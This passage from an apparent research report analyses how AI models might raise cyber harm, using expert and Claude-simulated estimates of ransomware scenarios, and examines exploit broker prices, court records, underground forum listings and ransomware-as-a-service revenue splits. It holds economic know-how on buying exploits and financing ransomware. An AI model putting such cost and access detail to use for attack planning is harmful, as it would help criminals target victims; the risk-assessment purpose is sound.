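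To calculate the probability of success, they divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' tactics, and include only steps where failure would ruin the attack. They then estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the previous one worked, and multiply the results.

Estimators then judge how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks, or standard tests. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs. Each estimator is told the hardest task that a model can solve and estimates, for example, how many groups would attack if they had that model.

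For ransomware against small companies, nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make. Recruiting people for so much work was difficult, and 34 of the 43 experts approached did not take part. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists.

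The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks one estimator, draws a random value for each factor from that person's range, and multiplies the values. After many rounds, the results show how widely the estimates of annual harm vary.

### Ransomware against small companies

Murray and colleagues show how they worked out one baseline, in which groups of about ten people rent ransomware and break in through a flaw in a system exposed to the internet. They steal data before encrypting it so they can also threaten to publish it. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

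| Factor in the baseline | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Exploring the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
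| Keeping control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the victim's systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Getting the ransom | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The low and high estimates are the 5th and 95th percentiles. Scouting for targets and preparing tools count as certain to succeed.

The figure of ten groups comes from a chain of estimates. Murray and colleagues start with 700 affiliates of ransomware services and assume that about 200 are groups of the right size, and that 40% of those groups attack companies of the relevant size. They then take 40% as the share that both steal and encrypt data, and 29% as the share that get in by exploiting a vulnerability. That leaves nine or ten groups.

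The estimate of 200 attempts comes from weighing three calculations. The group's working time would allow about 150 a year. Past numbers of successful attacks suggest 350, and the income needed to keep a team motivated suggests 400. The last two figures depend on an assumed success rate of about 10%.

Multiplying the most likely values for the steps up to encryption gives a success rate of about 6.4%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would then encrypt about 128 companies' systems. If 30% of those companies paid the $100,000 that these groups aim for on average, the 38 or so ransoms would total about $3.8 million. The model also counts the victims' recovery costs, which would add to that total. The simulation uses whole ranges instead of the most likely values, so its average can be quite different.

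### Seven scenarios out of nine

With the AI models of late 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for the amateur's phishing. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's estimate that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average. The two decreases may therefore result more from how Claude makes estimates than from the effects of AI on attacks. The models they considered are now far behind the best available, so the count of seven applies only to 2025.

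No single factor explained most of the change across the scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one could be insignificant in another. Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. An assessor who looks only at cost would miss increases that come from a higher success rate or greater damage.

Murray and colleagues also separate several kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the total number of attempted attacks with AI divided by the total without it. If AI raised the number of groups in the example from 10 to 15 and the attempts per group from 200 to 300, volume uplift would be 4,500/2,000, or 2.25. Target uplift is how much AI helps attackers of small victims move on to larger, better-defended ones. It has no simple formula, so they compare the paired scenarios. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware, where AI increased attacks on small companies more than on large ones.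 For sabotage, the number of attackers rose more for large electricity suppliers, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

They suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This caution is justified because, in the one scenario that both people and Claude estimated, the people expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

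The model also handles rare disasters poorly. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of cyber harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had to allow for such extremes intuitively while estimating an average, and that modeling the extremes separately would probably be more accurate.

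### Where money enters the model

Murray and colleagues define the attackers in their scenarios by RAND's levels and adopt RAND's dollar ceilings on budgets for the criminal ones. These ceilings help determine which attackers are in each scenario, but they aren't part of the formula for harm.

Murray and colleagues used prices to check whether money would limit how many attacks a ransomware group could attempt. They found exploits for roughly $10,000 to $50,000, along with cheaper tools for disguising malware, and put hardware and software at a few thousand dollars a month. The ransomware service takes about 20% of each ransom, which the group owes only after a victim pays. Murray and colleagues concluded that money would not limit the number of attacks, and entered "No limit".

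Marginal cost matters for organized criminals as well as for states, at least when their targets share a flaw. RAND's point about reuse helps explain why. If a group uses a $50,000 exploit 200 times, the exploit adds only $250 to the cost of each attempt.

Some of the experts argued that the hardest part of entering the ransomware business is getting a service to accept you. LockBit, once the most active such service, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. A model that writes better exploits doesn't lower that deposit, so a new group might have the skill to attack and still be unable to join.

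Murray and colleagues decided that money set no limit and left it out of their calculation, but they could have used it as a check. On the most likely values, one group would collect about four ransoms a year, or about $307,000 after paying the service its 20%. They cite an estimate that ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, though they doubt it fits this kind of group. Even ten salaries of $30,000, their rough figure for a Russian specialist, would use up almost all the income. At a success rate of 10%, their rounder figure, the group would collect six ransoms and keep $480,000, still far below $1.2 million. Either these groups spend less than the estimate, or they attack more often, succeed more often or collect larger ransoms than the baseline assumes.

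### Estimates against observed prices

The best reply to the second objection is that total harm may be the right thing to measure, but estimates of it depend heavily on judgment, while a court record of what someone paid for an exploit does not. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connects a benchmark score to a change in any of their factors. One of their nine experts gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for attackers with AI, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

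Replacing experts with language models makes estimates cheaper but doesn't show which estimates are right. Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests language models as panels of estimators, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios were biased upward.

Later work has the same difficulty. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula to compare AI developers' safety thresholds, but they describe all their parameter values as their own illustrative starting assumptions. Even the existing level of harm is uncertain. Their starting estimate is $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

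The reply has limits, though. An assessor who uses prices also relies on judgment to list an attack's components and choose the cheapest route. Many published prices are advertised prices that nobody may have paid. Even accurate prices don't measure how many people want to carry out an attack or what it would do to the victims. An assessor needs at least a rough estimate of both to decide whether a model will cause serious harm.

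Prices are most useful where the harm model has the least data on existing attacks. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody at that level attempts such an attack today, the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero doesn't give a useful forecast. An assessor can still compare an amateur's budget with the cost of the attack before and after AI to see whether it has become affordable. Estimating how many amateurs would then attempt it still requires judgment.

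## Do posted exploit prices match what buyers pay?

Comparing an attacker's budget with a tool's price only makes sense if someone could buy the tool at that price. Most published exploit prices are brokers' offers or sellers' asking prices, which don't show that anyone could. Transaction prices become public only when a company's files leak, a seller ends up in court, or the buyer or seller discloses them.

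Offer prices also exclude the broker's margin. They are what a broker pays a researcher, so an attacker who buys from the broker pays more, and outsiders rarely learn how much more.

### What brokers advertise

The best-known offers are for exploit chains that take over a phone remotely.

| Broker and date | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, November 2015 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Zerodium, January 2019 | $2 million | $2 million |
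| Zerodium, September 2019 | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Crowdfense, 2019 | Up to $3 million | Up to $3 million |
| Operation Zero, September 2023 | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | $5 million to $7 million | Up to $5 million |

Most of the older figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from press reports, leaks and court records. It is useful for finding the original documents, but it contains errors. For example, it dates Peter Williams's prison sentence to October 2025, when he had pleaded guilty but had not yet been sentenced. An assessor should check its figures against the originals before relying on them.

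Zerodium, a US exploit broker, appears to have stopped buying. SecurityWeek reported in March 2025 that the company appeared to have closed earlier that year. It had deleted its social media posts, and its website showed only an encryption key. People who quote its $2.5 million price for an Android exploit are therefore probably citing an offer that no longer stands. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, still had its price list online in April 2026, when TrendAI, a business unit of the security company Trend Micro, consulted it for *Edge Under Siege*.

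Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has been under US sanctions since 24 February 2026. The sanctions block its property in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with it, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, but they can't shut down the firm in St Petersburg. According to the compilation, its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, had already cut its $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. This needs confirming, because the news article cited for the cut is mainly about a new company that was itself offering $20 million. If the cut did happen, the original $20 million was probably closer to advertising than to a price.

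In *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022), Dellago, Simpson and Woods measured growth in such offers of about 44% a year, according to the compilation. At that rate, an offer would double in just under two years. Offers for iPhone chains have grown more slowly since 2019. At 44% a year, Zerodium's $2 million offer of January 2019 would have become about $12 million five years later, roughly twice what Crowdfense offered in 2024. Crowdfense's maximum rose from $3 million to $7 million over the same period, or about 18% a year. The 44% rate is therefore a poor basis for projecting a price list to late 2026, and a worse one for estimating transaction prices, which the study didn't measure.

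The highest offers also come with demanding conditions. Pesoli and colleagues note that the exploit chain must work remotely without any action by the victim, escape the sandbox (the enclosure that separates an app from the rest of the system), stay on the device, run reliably on specified versions and be hard to detect. People in the trade attributed the rise in offers to better defenses, which make exploits more complex and slower to develop. Offers for a single link of a chain are much lower. On its desktop list, Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit that raises an attacker's privileges on Windows and $1.5 million for a full Chrome chain.

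Exploits are cheaper still for edge devices, the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that sit between an organization's network and the internet. Crowdfense offers $50,000 to $100,000 for an exploit that runs an attacker's code on one of these devices, so an iPhone chain is priced 50 to 140 times as high. TrendAI argues that edge exploits are underpriced for the access they give, since attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims.

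TrendAI supports this with prizes from Pwn2Own, the hacking contest that its Zero Day Initiative runs. It calculates that Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone chain but only two to five times the prize for a small-office router. The router comparison is unreliable because prizes for a single router ran from $3,000 to $25,000, which makes Crowdfense's $50,000 anywhere from two to about seventeen times the prize. Calling edge exploits "underpriced" also assumes that prices should reflect usefulness. These exploits are cheap at both the contest and the broker, which suggests that edge devices are easier to break and that many researchers can supply the exploits.

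### What buyers have paid

Charlie Miller, a US security researcher, described one of the first publicly documented sales in a 2007 paper. According to the compilation, a US government agency offered him $80,000 for a Linux zero-day if it worked on a particular version. They settled on $50,000 without that condition, five times the $10,000 that another government agency had offered for the same exploit.

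The largest set of transaction prices comes from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015. Vlad Tsyrklevich analyzed its purchases that year. Zerodium published its first price list a few months later, so the prices Hacking Team paid can be compared with a broker's advertised prices from about the same time. All these figures come from the compilation.

| Exploit | Hacking Team paid | Terms | Zerodium offered, November 2015 |
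|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Flash (three sales, 2013 to 2015) | $39,000 to $45,000 | Non-exclusive, bought from the developer | $80,000, including a sandbox escape |
| Adobe Reader | $80,500 | Exclusive, bought through the broker Netragard | $80,000 |
| Windows privilege escalation | $95,000 | Exclusive, bought through another broker | $50,000 |

Hacking Team paid about half of Zerodium's advertised price for Flash, the full price for Reader and nearly double for Windows. The terms of sale explain some of these differences. The Flash developer could sell the same exploits to other customers. The two brokers' prices included their own margins, whereas Zerodium was advertising what it would pay a researcher. Even so, the figures don't support a general rule that real prices are a fraction of advertised ones.

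The emails also record some bargaining. Netragard had listed its Reader exploit at $100,000 and accepted about a fifth less, while the Windows seller started at $150,000 and accepted over a third less. Both sellers were established and knew the buyer, yet their asking prices were still well above what they accepted.

Max Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict, told Tech Monitor that Hacking Team had struggled to find zero-days to buy. Loeb (2016), summarizing Tsyrklevich's analysis, describes a high level of distrust between buyers and sellers.

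A buyer in a hurry may pay more than any posted price. The Washington Post later reported that in March 2016 the FBI paid the Australian firm Azimuth Security $900,000 for a way past the passcode of one iPhone 5C. At the time, Zerodium's standing offer for a remote iPhone takeover was $500,000. The FBI needed that particular phone opened, but it didn't need a remote attack because it already had the phone.

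Maximum prices are also a poor guide to the average sale. Netragard's sales averaged $17,000 to $18,000 in the late 2000s, although one reached $200,000. Zerodium reportedly spent $1 million to $3 million a month in 2019. At $2 million for an iPhone chain, it could have bought at most one a month, leaving no more than $1 million for everything else.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

The most detailed recent record of zero-day sales comes from the prosecution of Peter Williams, a Trenchant executive who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. The US Treasury has since confirmed that the broker was Operation Zero.

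Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the deals, drawing on court papers. In April 2022 Williams contacted the broker under the name John Taylor and signed a contract worth about $240,000 for his first exploit. The broker agreed to pay more once it had confirmed the exploit worked, and more again if he updated it to keep it working. A contract dated 4 December 2023 set a price of $2 million for a single tool. In one deal he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

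He made his last sale in June 2025, when he already knew that the FBI was investigating the theft. The price was $500,000, to be paid in one installment of $300,000 and then two of $100,000. He received the $300,000. In August, before the final payment was due, FBI agents confronted him with their evidence and he confessed. He pleaded guilty that October, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

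According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the contracts were worth up to $4 million and Williams received $1.3 million. (Zero Day reports that the promised total was more than $4 million and that he may have received more than the recorded sum.) The Justice Department's figures average about $500,000 promised and $162,500 received for each of the eight components, but prices varied widely. The three contracts with known prices total $2.74 million, which leaves roughly $250,000 each for the other five.

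The compilation divides Operation Zero's $20 million offer by the average of $162,500 and gets a ratio of more than 120, which it calls "the single most important data point in modern pricing analysis". The comparison is weak, partly because the $20 million was for a full chain that takes over a phone without any action by its owner, while prosecutors describe Williams's goods as components. Williams had also stolen them, so he couldn't openly invite rival bids or sue if the broker cheated him, and he could profit at almost any price because he hadn't paid for their development. The $162,500 also leaves out later payments that the broker had agreed to make, because it averages only what Williams had collected when the FBI caught him.

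The court papers contain a much better test. According to them, the $2 million contract "was consistent with a public bug bounty" that the broker had advertised in September 2023. In that case, the broker agreed to pay about what it had advertised, even to an anonymous seller.

Williams was paid less than he was promised, though. If he received $1.3 million in all, including $300,000 from the June 2025 sale, the other seven components brought in $1 million. He therefore collected at most half of the $2 million, and probably less, since some of the $1 million must have come from the other contracts.

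Williams also accepted that the thefts had cost Trenchant $35 million. This is an estimate of the company's loss rather than a price, but it suggests that an exploit can be worth far more to the firm that developed it than a thief can get for it. An attacker who finds a corrupt insider may pay much less than the exploit cost to develop.

### Do brokers pay 30% to 70% of what they advertise?

According to the compilation, brokers pay 30% to 70% of the maximum prices they advertise. It attributes this range to Dellago, Simpson and Woods in one place but gives no source in another, and it provides no supporting quotation or data.

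Its addendum offers a different explanation of the gap, which doesn't fit the rule but isn't right either. The addendum treats brokers' commissions of about 15% to 17% as the difference between advertised and realized prices, which would mean that sellers get 83% to 85% of the advertised price. But a commission comes out of what the final buyer pays, whereas an advertised offer is what the broker says it will pay the seller.

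The documented sales don't establish whether buyers pay posted prices. Miller accepted 63% of his highest offer, but in exchange for the removal of a condition. Hacking Team paid 63% and 81% of two sellers' asking prices, which aren't brokers' offers. Williams's $2 million contract roughly matched an advertised offer, and he had received about a third of the total his contracts promised when his arrest ended the payments. The rule may still hold for Zerodium or Crowdfense, whose individual purchases are secret. Without evidence that it does, an assessor has no good reason to treat half of a broker's offer as the market price.

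### What sellers ask on underground forums

The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for zero-day exploits on underground sites from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32% were for Microsoft products, 15% for WordPress (mostly for third-party plug-ins) and 7% for Fortinet's network products. Exploits that run code remotely made up 34% of the advertisements, and those that raise an attacker's privileges on a machine made up 27%. These products differ from the exploit chains for phones at the top of brokers' lists.

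Some of the deals closed in less than six hours, so at least some buyers take the advertisements seriously. They have to trust much of what the sellers tell them. A quarter of the sellers said their exploit worked on current versions of the software, and a third said it needed no login details, but BI.ZONE's researchers reported no independent confirmation of what the exploits could do.

According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the vulnerabilities offered for sale never received a public description. This could mean that most of these exploits are real and software makers still don't know about the flaws, or equally that many of the flaws don't exist.

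Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* covers 2023 and 2024, and puts the average asking price at about $100,000 for exploits that run code remotely and $60,000 for those that raise privileges. These averages come from only a little over 20 listings. Individual listings can be compared with Crowdfense's offers for similar exploits.

| Exploit | Forum asking price | Crowdfense's offer |
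|---|---|---|
| iPhone chain, April 2026 | $17,000, exclusive | $5 million to $7 million |
| Fortinet remote access gateway, 2024 | About $60,000, exclusive | $100,000 |
| Windows privilege escalation, 2023–24 | $60,000 to $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Microsoft Outlook, 2023–24 | Nearly $2 million | $300,000 |

The Fortinet and Windows prices are reasonably close to the broker's. Of the other two, one is far higher and the other far lower. The seller of the Outlook exploit asked for more than six times what Crowdfense would pay, and there is no evidence that anyone bought it. SecurityBrief Asia, which reported the Outlook listing, quotes a warning that some exploits for sale are fake or incomplete and that many real deals probably take place in private.

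The iPhone listing is harder to believe. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records the seller's claim to have an exploit chain that works through iMessage or the Safari browser, gives access to messages, photos and stored passwords, and is 95% stable on a recent version of iOS. A seller who had this could have asked Crowdfense for about 300 times as much. The seller may have a real but much more limited exploit, or the listing may be a fraud.

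If an exploit listing costs *a* and a share *q* of such listings are genuine, a buyer who can't tell which are genuine pays *a*/*q* on average for each working exploit. If a $60,000 Fortinet listing has a one-in-two chance of being genuine, a working exploit costs $120,000 on average, slightly more than Crowdfense's offer. A working exploit bought through $17,000 iPhone listings would cost as much as a $5 million chain if only about one in 294 listings were genuine. An assessor who enters $17,000 as the price of breaking into an iPhone assumes that every such listing is genuine, and would wrongly conclude that small-time criminals can already afford the attack.

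Some forum prices are closer to what brokers offer. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes an $80,000 exploit for Joomla, a system for building websites. Zerodium offered $100,000 for the same type of exploit in 2019. Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that prices in a criminal market were similar to or higher than those in legitimate markets, which suggests that criminals don't generally get exploits cheaply.

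### How the terms change the price

Exclusivity has the clearest effect. The seller of the Fortinet exploit wanted twice as much for an exclusive sale. The iPhone seller wanted $900 to $3,000 for a non-exclusive copy, so exclusivity multiplied the price by at least five. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* argues that buyers who don't know who else owns an exploit have an incentive to use it quickly, before it stops working. Paying for exclusivity doesn't remove the risk, because the broker or the developer may secretly resell the exploit. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians.

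Paying in instalments gives the seller a reason not to offer the same exploit to several customers. According to the NATO Association of Canada, instalments became the convention in this market because buyers wanted some assurance that sellers wouldn't do this. Hacking Team paid half the price of one Flash exploit up front and the rest in two monthly instalments. Smeets notes that such payments could stop if someone found the exploit in use elsewhere.

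A buyer should therefore expect to pay less than an exploit's full contract price. If, for illustration, the exploit in Williams's last contract had a 20% chance of failing before each of the two later payments, the expected total would be $300,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 + 0.8² × $100,000, or $444,000. The buyer would save $56,000 on average because the seller bears the risk of a patch.

Some governments demand more reliability and stealth than others. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) writes that US buyers pay for very high levels of accuracy, stealth and trust, while China buys in a more decentralized way. The price of an exploit made to US standards can therefore overstate what a less careful attacker needs to spend.

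The price also depends on the seller's reputation, which Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals*, a study of underground exploit sales, lists as a factor alongside the type of exploit, how widespread the target is and how many copies the seller will sell. Researchers without a reputation or contacts can rely on a broker's in return for a commission. A broker known as the Grugq took 15% of about $1 million in sales in 2012. One of these was an iPhone exploit for which a US government contractor paid $250,000, so the developer would have received $212,500. Either figure could accurately be reported as the price, but the buyer needed $250,000.

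### Who is allowed to buy

Most of these brokers restrict who can buy from them. Crowdfense sells to a selected group of institutional clients. Trenchant sold only to the US government and its allies. According to Lawfare, many US agencies have a legitimate need for hacking tools but lack the size or the skills to build them, so private firms supply them. Outsiders can see even less of the trade in China, where brokers once published open offers. TrendAI found that most have disappeared from public view after changes in regulation.

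A criminal gang with $7 million could match Crowdfense's best offer for an iPhone chain but couldn't buy from Crowdfense. It would have to find a researcher willing to sell to criminals, and might have to pay extra for the risk. In 2021 Security Affairs reported that one criminal was offering $3 million for a zero-day that ran code without any action by the victim. Zerodium was then offering up to $1 million for a similar exploit on Windows 10. The article doesn't show that anyone accepted the criminal's offer.

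The restrictions sometimes fail. Williams's components were for the exclusive use of the US government and selected allies, but they went to Operation Zero, a broker whose customers include the Russian government. Operation Zero then sold them to at least one unauthorized user, according to the Treasury. The sanctions also cover Oleg Kucherov, a Russian accused of helping the firm's founder. US officials believe Kucherov belongs to Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. They haven't said that Trickbot bought any of the exploits, but the connection makes it harder to assume that a broker for governments has no ties to a ransomware gang.

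For the price rule, *P* has to be the price of the cheapest route open to the particular attacker. Suppose a gang has $1 million and an assessor notes that Crowdfense pays $100,000 for a Fortinet exploit. At that price the gang could afford ten, so an AI model that writes one for $20,000 only saves it money. But if nobody will sell to the gang, the model lets it carry out an attack it couldn't buy at any price. The gang could still do this without AI by buying the exploit listed on the forum for $60,000, but only if that exploit works.

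## What criminal services cost, and why many need little money up front

A gang that can't buy from an exploit broker can still rent ransomware, often paying nothing until a victim pays a ransom. An assessor who counts the full cost of the ransomware in the attacker's starting budget will therefore overestimate how much money the attack takes. Money matters more for getting into the victim's network and for covering expenses during the months a group may have to wait for its first ransom.

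### Paying out of the ransom

A ransomware service can charge its affiliates a subscription, a one-time deposit to join, a share of each ransom, or some combination of these. Affiliates owe the subscription whether or not their attacks succeed, but they owe a share only when a victim pays.

LockBit took a share of each ransom in addition to its deposit of one bitcoin. The US Department of Justice alleges that Dimitry Khoroshev, its developer and administrator, typically received 20% of each ransom, while the affiliate who carried out the attack kept 80%. In return, Khoroshev arranged the design of the ransomware, recruited affiliates, maintained their control panel and ran a website that published the data of victims who refused to pay. The Hindu reports that prosecutors put total ransoms at $500 million or more, from over 2,500 victims. Khoroshev allegedly received at least $100 million,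 which is consistent with a 20% share, though both figures come from the same prosecutors.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the company's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median ransom payment was $139,875, down from $150,000 a year earlier, and that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay. Suppose an affiliate on LockBit's terms encrypts the systems of ten companies and three pay the median. The ransoms total $419,625, of which the service takes $83,925 and the affiliate keeps $335,700.

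If the service instead charged a flat $83,925 in advance, the affiliate would end up with the same amount but would have to find the money first. An attacker at RAND's OC2 level, with $10,000, couldn't do that, and an affiliate who did pay the fee would lose all of it if no victim paid a ransom. Under revenue sharing, the service carries that part of the risk, and the affiliate needs no money up front for the ransomware beyond any deposit.

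An affiliate in good standing already gets ransomware without paying anything up front, so an AI model that writes ransomware can't make it newly affordable. At most, the affiliate saves the service's 20% share, which is $27,975 on a median ransom. To keep that money, the affiliate would also have to replace the service's control panel and leak site. Someone whom no service will accept could use the same model to get working ransomware they otherwise wouldn't have.

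The affiliate's income is less certain than the split. Verizon also compared the victims ransomware groups announced with payments into the groups' cryptocurrency wallets. In the median group, about 9% of announced victims had paid. At that rate, ten victims would bring the affiliate about $101,000 on average if every ransom were the median amount. But 9% is probably too low for real attacks, because groups repost old breaches and invent new ones to look successful. Victims who pay quickly may also never appear on a leak site. The 31% payment rate in Verizon's other data is a better basis for the example, though it also depends on which victims' cases reached Verizon.

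### Trust, skill and the wait for a first ransom

LockBit's deposit alone would have kept out some attackers. A bitcoin cost more than $10,000 throughout 2021, 2022 and 2023, so an OC2 attacker couldn't have paid the deposit from its budget for a single operation. An established group could have paid it from the proceeds of one successful attack. But some of the experts consulted by Murray and colleagues argued that getting accepted by a service may be harder than paying for it.

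Allodi met a similar barrier when he set out to study a Russian market for exploits and malware, and took about six months to gain admission. The administrators wanted applicants to show that they controlled identities on affiliated Russian hacking forums and had been active there. Allodi had to build a credible profile, which took some knowledge of Russian but no large payment. The market introduced these checks after Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, and had relaxed them somewhat by 2017.

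Skill also limits who can profit from a rented tool. Check Point Research (2026), describing criminals' use of AI in January and February 2026, concluded that the critical difference was combining expertise in the field with a method for working with AI. Service operators who take a share of the revenue have their own reason to care about skill, since they earn nothing from an affiliate who never collects a ransom.

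Revenue sharing doesn't cover the affiliate's living costs either. The group of ten in Murray and colleagues' baseline waits about three months for each ransom. At the $30,000 salaries used earlier, its living costs come to $75,000, far above the OC2 ceiling and easily within OC3. An assessor shouldn't always add this to the budget, because people with savings, another job or income from other crimes can wait without raising extra money. For a group without those resources, an attack with no purchase price can still be hard to finance.

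### How much of a crime was for sale

An affiliate who has ransomware still needs access to a victim's network, tools to move through it and a way to turn the proceeds into spendable money. These are easier to buy from strangers when they are standardized, because buyers can compare offers and switch sellers. A tool made for one customer requires more trust, since the buyer can't easily replace it and the seller can't easily sell it to anyone else.

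In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues studied eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. They listed 13 components that profit-seeking cybercriminals might want to buy, then trained a program to sort about 44,000 listings into categories. They used buyers' feedback as a minimum count of sales. They found offers for ten of the components but none, even by keyword search, for the other three: malicious JavaScript, code that alters the banking pages a victim sees, and "customer service" for victims, such as help for those trying to pay.

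The closed forum that Allodi studied sold more expensive goods. He recorded 38 packages offered between 2010 and 2017, which contained 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities. The table gives asking prices from both studies. These prices are historical and shouldn't be used as estimates for 2026.

| Goods | Offers studied | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous markets, 2011–2017** | | | |
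| Stolen card details and other means of cashing out | 12,125 | $14.85 | $9,756 |
| Hacked servers, proxies and website building | 664 | $8.72 | $1,695 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $7.34 | $1,606 |
| Ransomware, keyloggers and other malware | 310 | $5.45 | $1,984 |
| Botnets and denial-of-service attacks | 125 | $14.73 | $2,475 |
| Exploits | 115 | $5.26 | $500 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | $5.41 | $919 |
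| **Closed Russian forum, 2010–2017** | | | |
| Exploit kits, rented for a week to a month | 6 | $400 | $2,000 |
| Malware packages with exploits built in | 6 | $1,250 | $4,000 |
| Standalone exploit packages | 26 | $3,000 | $8,000 |

Paying the median price of about $5 for malware or an exploit didn't necessarily get the buyer a working attack. Exploits on the anonymous markets were generally low-value products, such as malicious macros for Microsoft Office. Some listings for botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were only tutorials, which van Wegberg and colleagues distinguish from doing the work for the buyer. Exploits on the Russian forum were also mostly for disclosed vulnerabilities, but the forum punished fraudulent sellers and most sellers used its escrow service. Better goods and greater trust probably both contributed to the forum's higher prices.

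Sales on the anonymous markets were small. Components for criminal businesses brought in at least $8 million over the whole period, about 93% of it from cashing out. Exploits earned only $17,603. By comparison, the FBI estimated that ransomware took in over $1 billion in 2016 alone. Van Wegberg and colleagues reasoned that such profits should have drawn many more buyers if newcomers could simply buy the parts of a ransomware business. They concluded that criminals still couldn't outsource some critical parts of the work.

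That conclusion is plausible, but these markets were a poor place to look for ransomware services. They suited one-off sales to strangers, and van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that subscriptions and affiliate programs fit them badly. An affiliate who paid a ransomware service 20% of each ransom wouldn't have appeared in the study's sales figures. The study shows that criminals couldn't buy a complete business on an anonymous market, but it doesn't show how much they could get through people they knew.

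### Bundles, rentals and the effect of price

Renting also lowered the cost of exploits on Allodi's forum. An exploit kit is a web server that tries several exploits on the computers of visitors whom criminals redirect to it. The median kit contained seven exploits and cost $400 to rent, or about $57 per exploit. Standalone packages usually contained one exploit and had a median price of $3,000. Buyers could keep the exploit but had to deliver it to victims without a kit's help. Rental prices for kits fell over the period, while prices for malware packages rose, but both trends are uncertain because there were only six of each.

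Kit sellers maintained their kits, added new exploits and repackaged old ones to avoid detection. An assessor who added up the standalone prices of seven exploits in a kit would get $21,000, although an attacker could use them all for $400. The attacker would still have to pay for malware to install and, in some cases, for a supply of victims.

Allodi then checked whether attackers used the cheaper packages more. He took 78 exploits that had been on the forum for at least a year and looked for them in the security company Symantec's attack records, which mostly cover mass attacks on ordinary computers. He found 66. In his final statistical model, an exploit whose package cost twice as much had roughly half the odds of being used at scale, compared with exploits of similar severity that drew similar discussion on the forum.

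This supports the idea that prices influence which attacks criminals carry out, but not very strongly. Only 12 of the 78 exploits were missing from Symantec's records, so a model has few such cases to learn from. Sellers may also have charged more for exploits that buyers wanted to use quietly, and Symantec would have been less likely to see those.

In *Go See a Specialist?*, van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020) report that the seller's profile predicted how well a cybercrime product sold better than the product's features did. An average price may therefore hide large differences between apparently identical tools, and an attacker who buys a cheaper one from an unknown seller may get less for the money.

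### What access to a network is worth

An affiliate can skip the break-in by getting access from an initial access broker. Advertised prices for access are useful evidence, but they cover only part of the trade. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, noted that brokers in many cases install malware directly for another group instead of advertising the access on a forum. If the broker takes a share of the ransom in return, the access may have no separate price.

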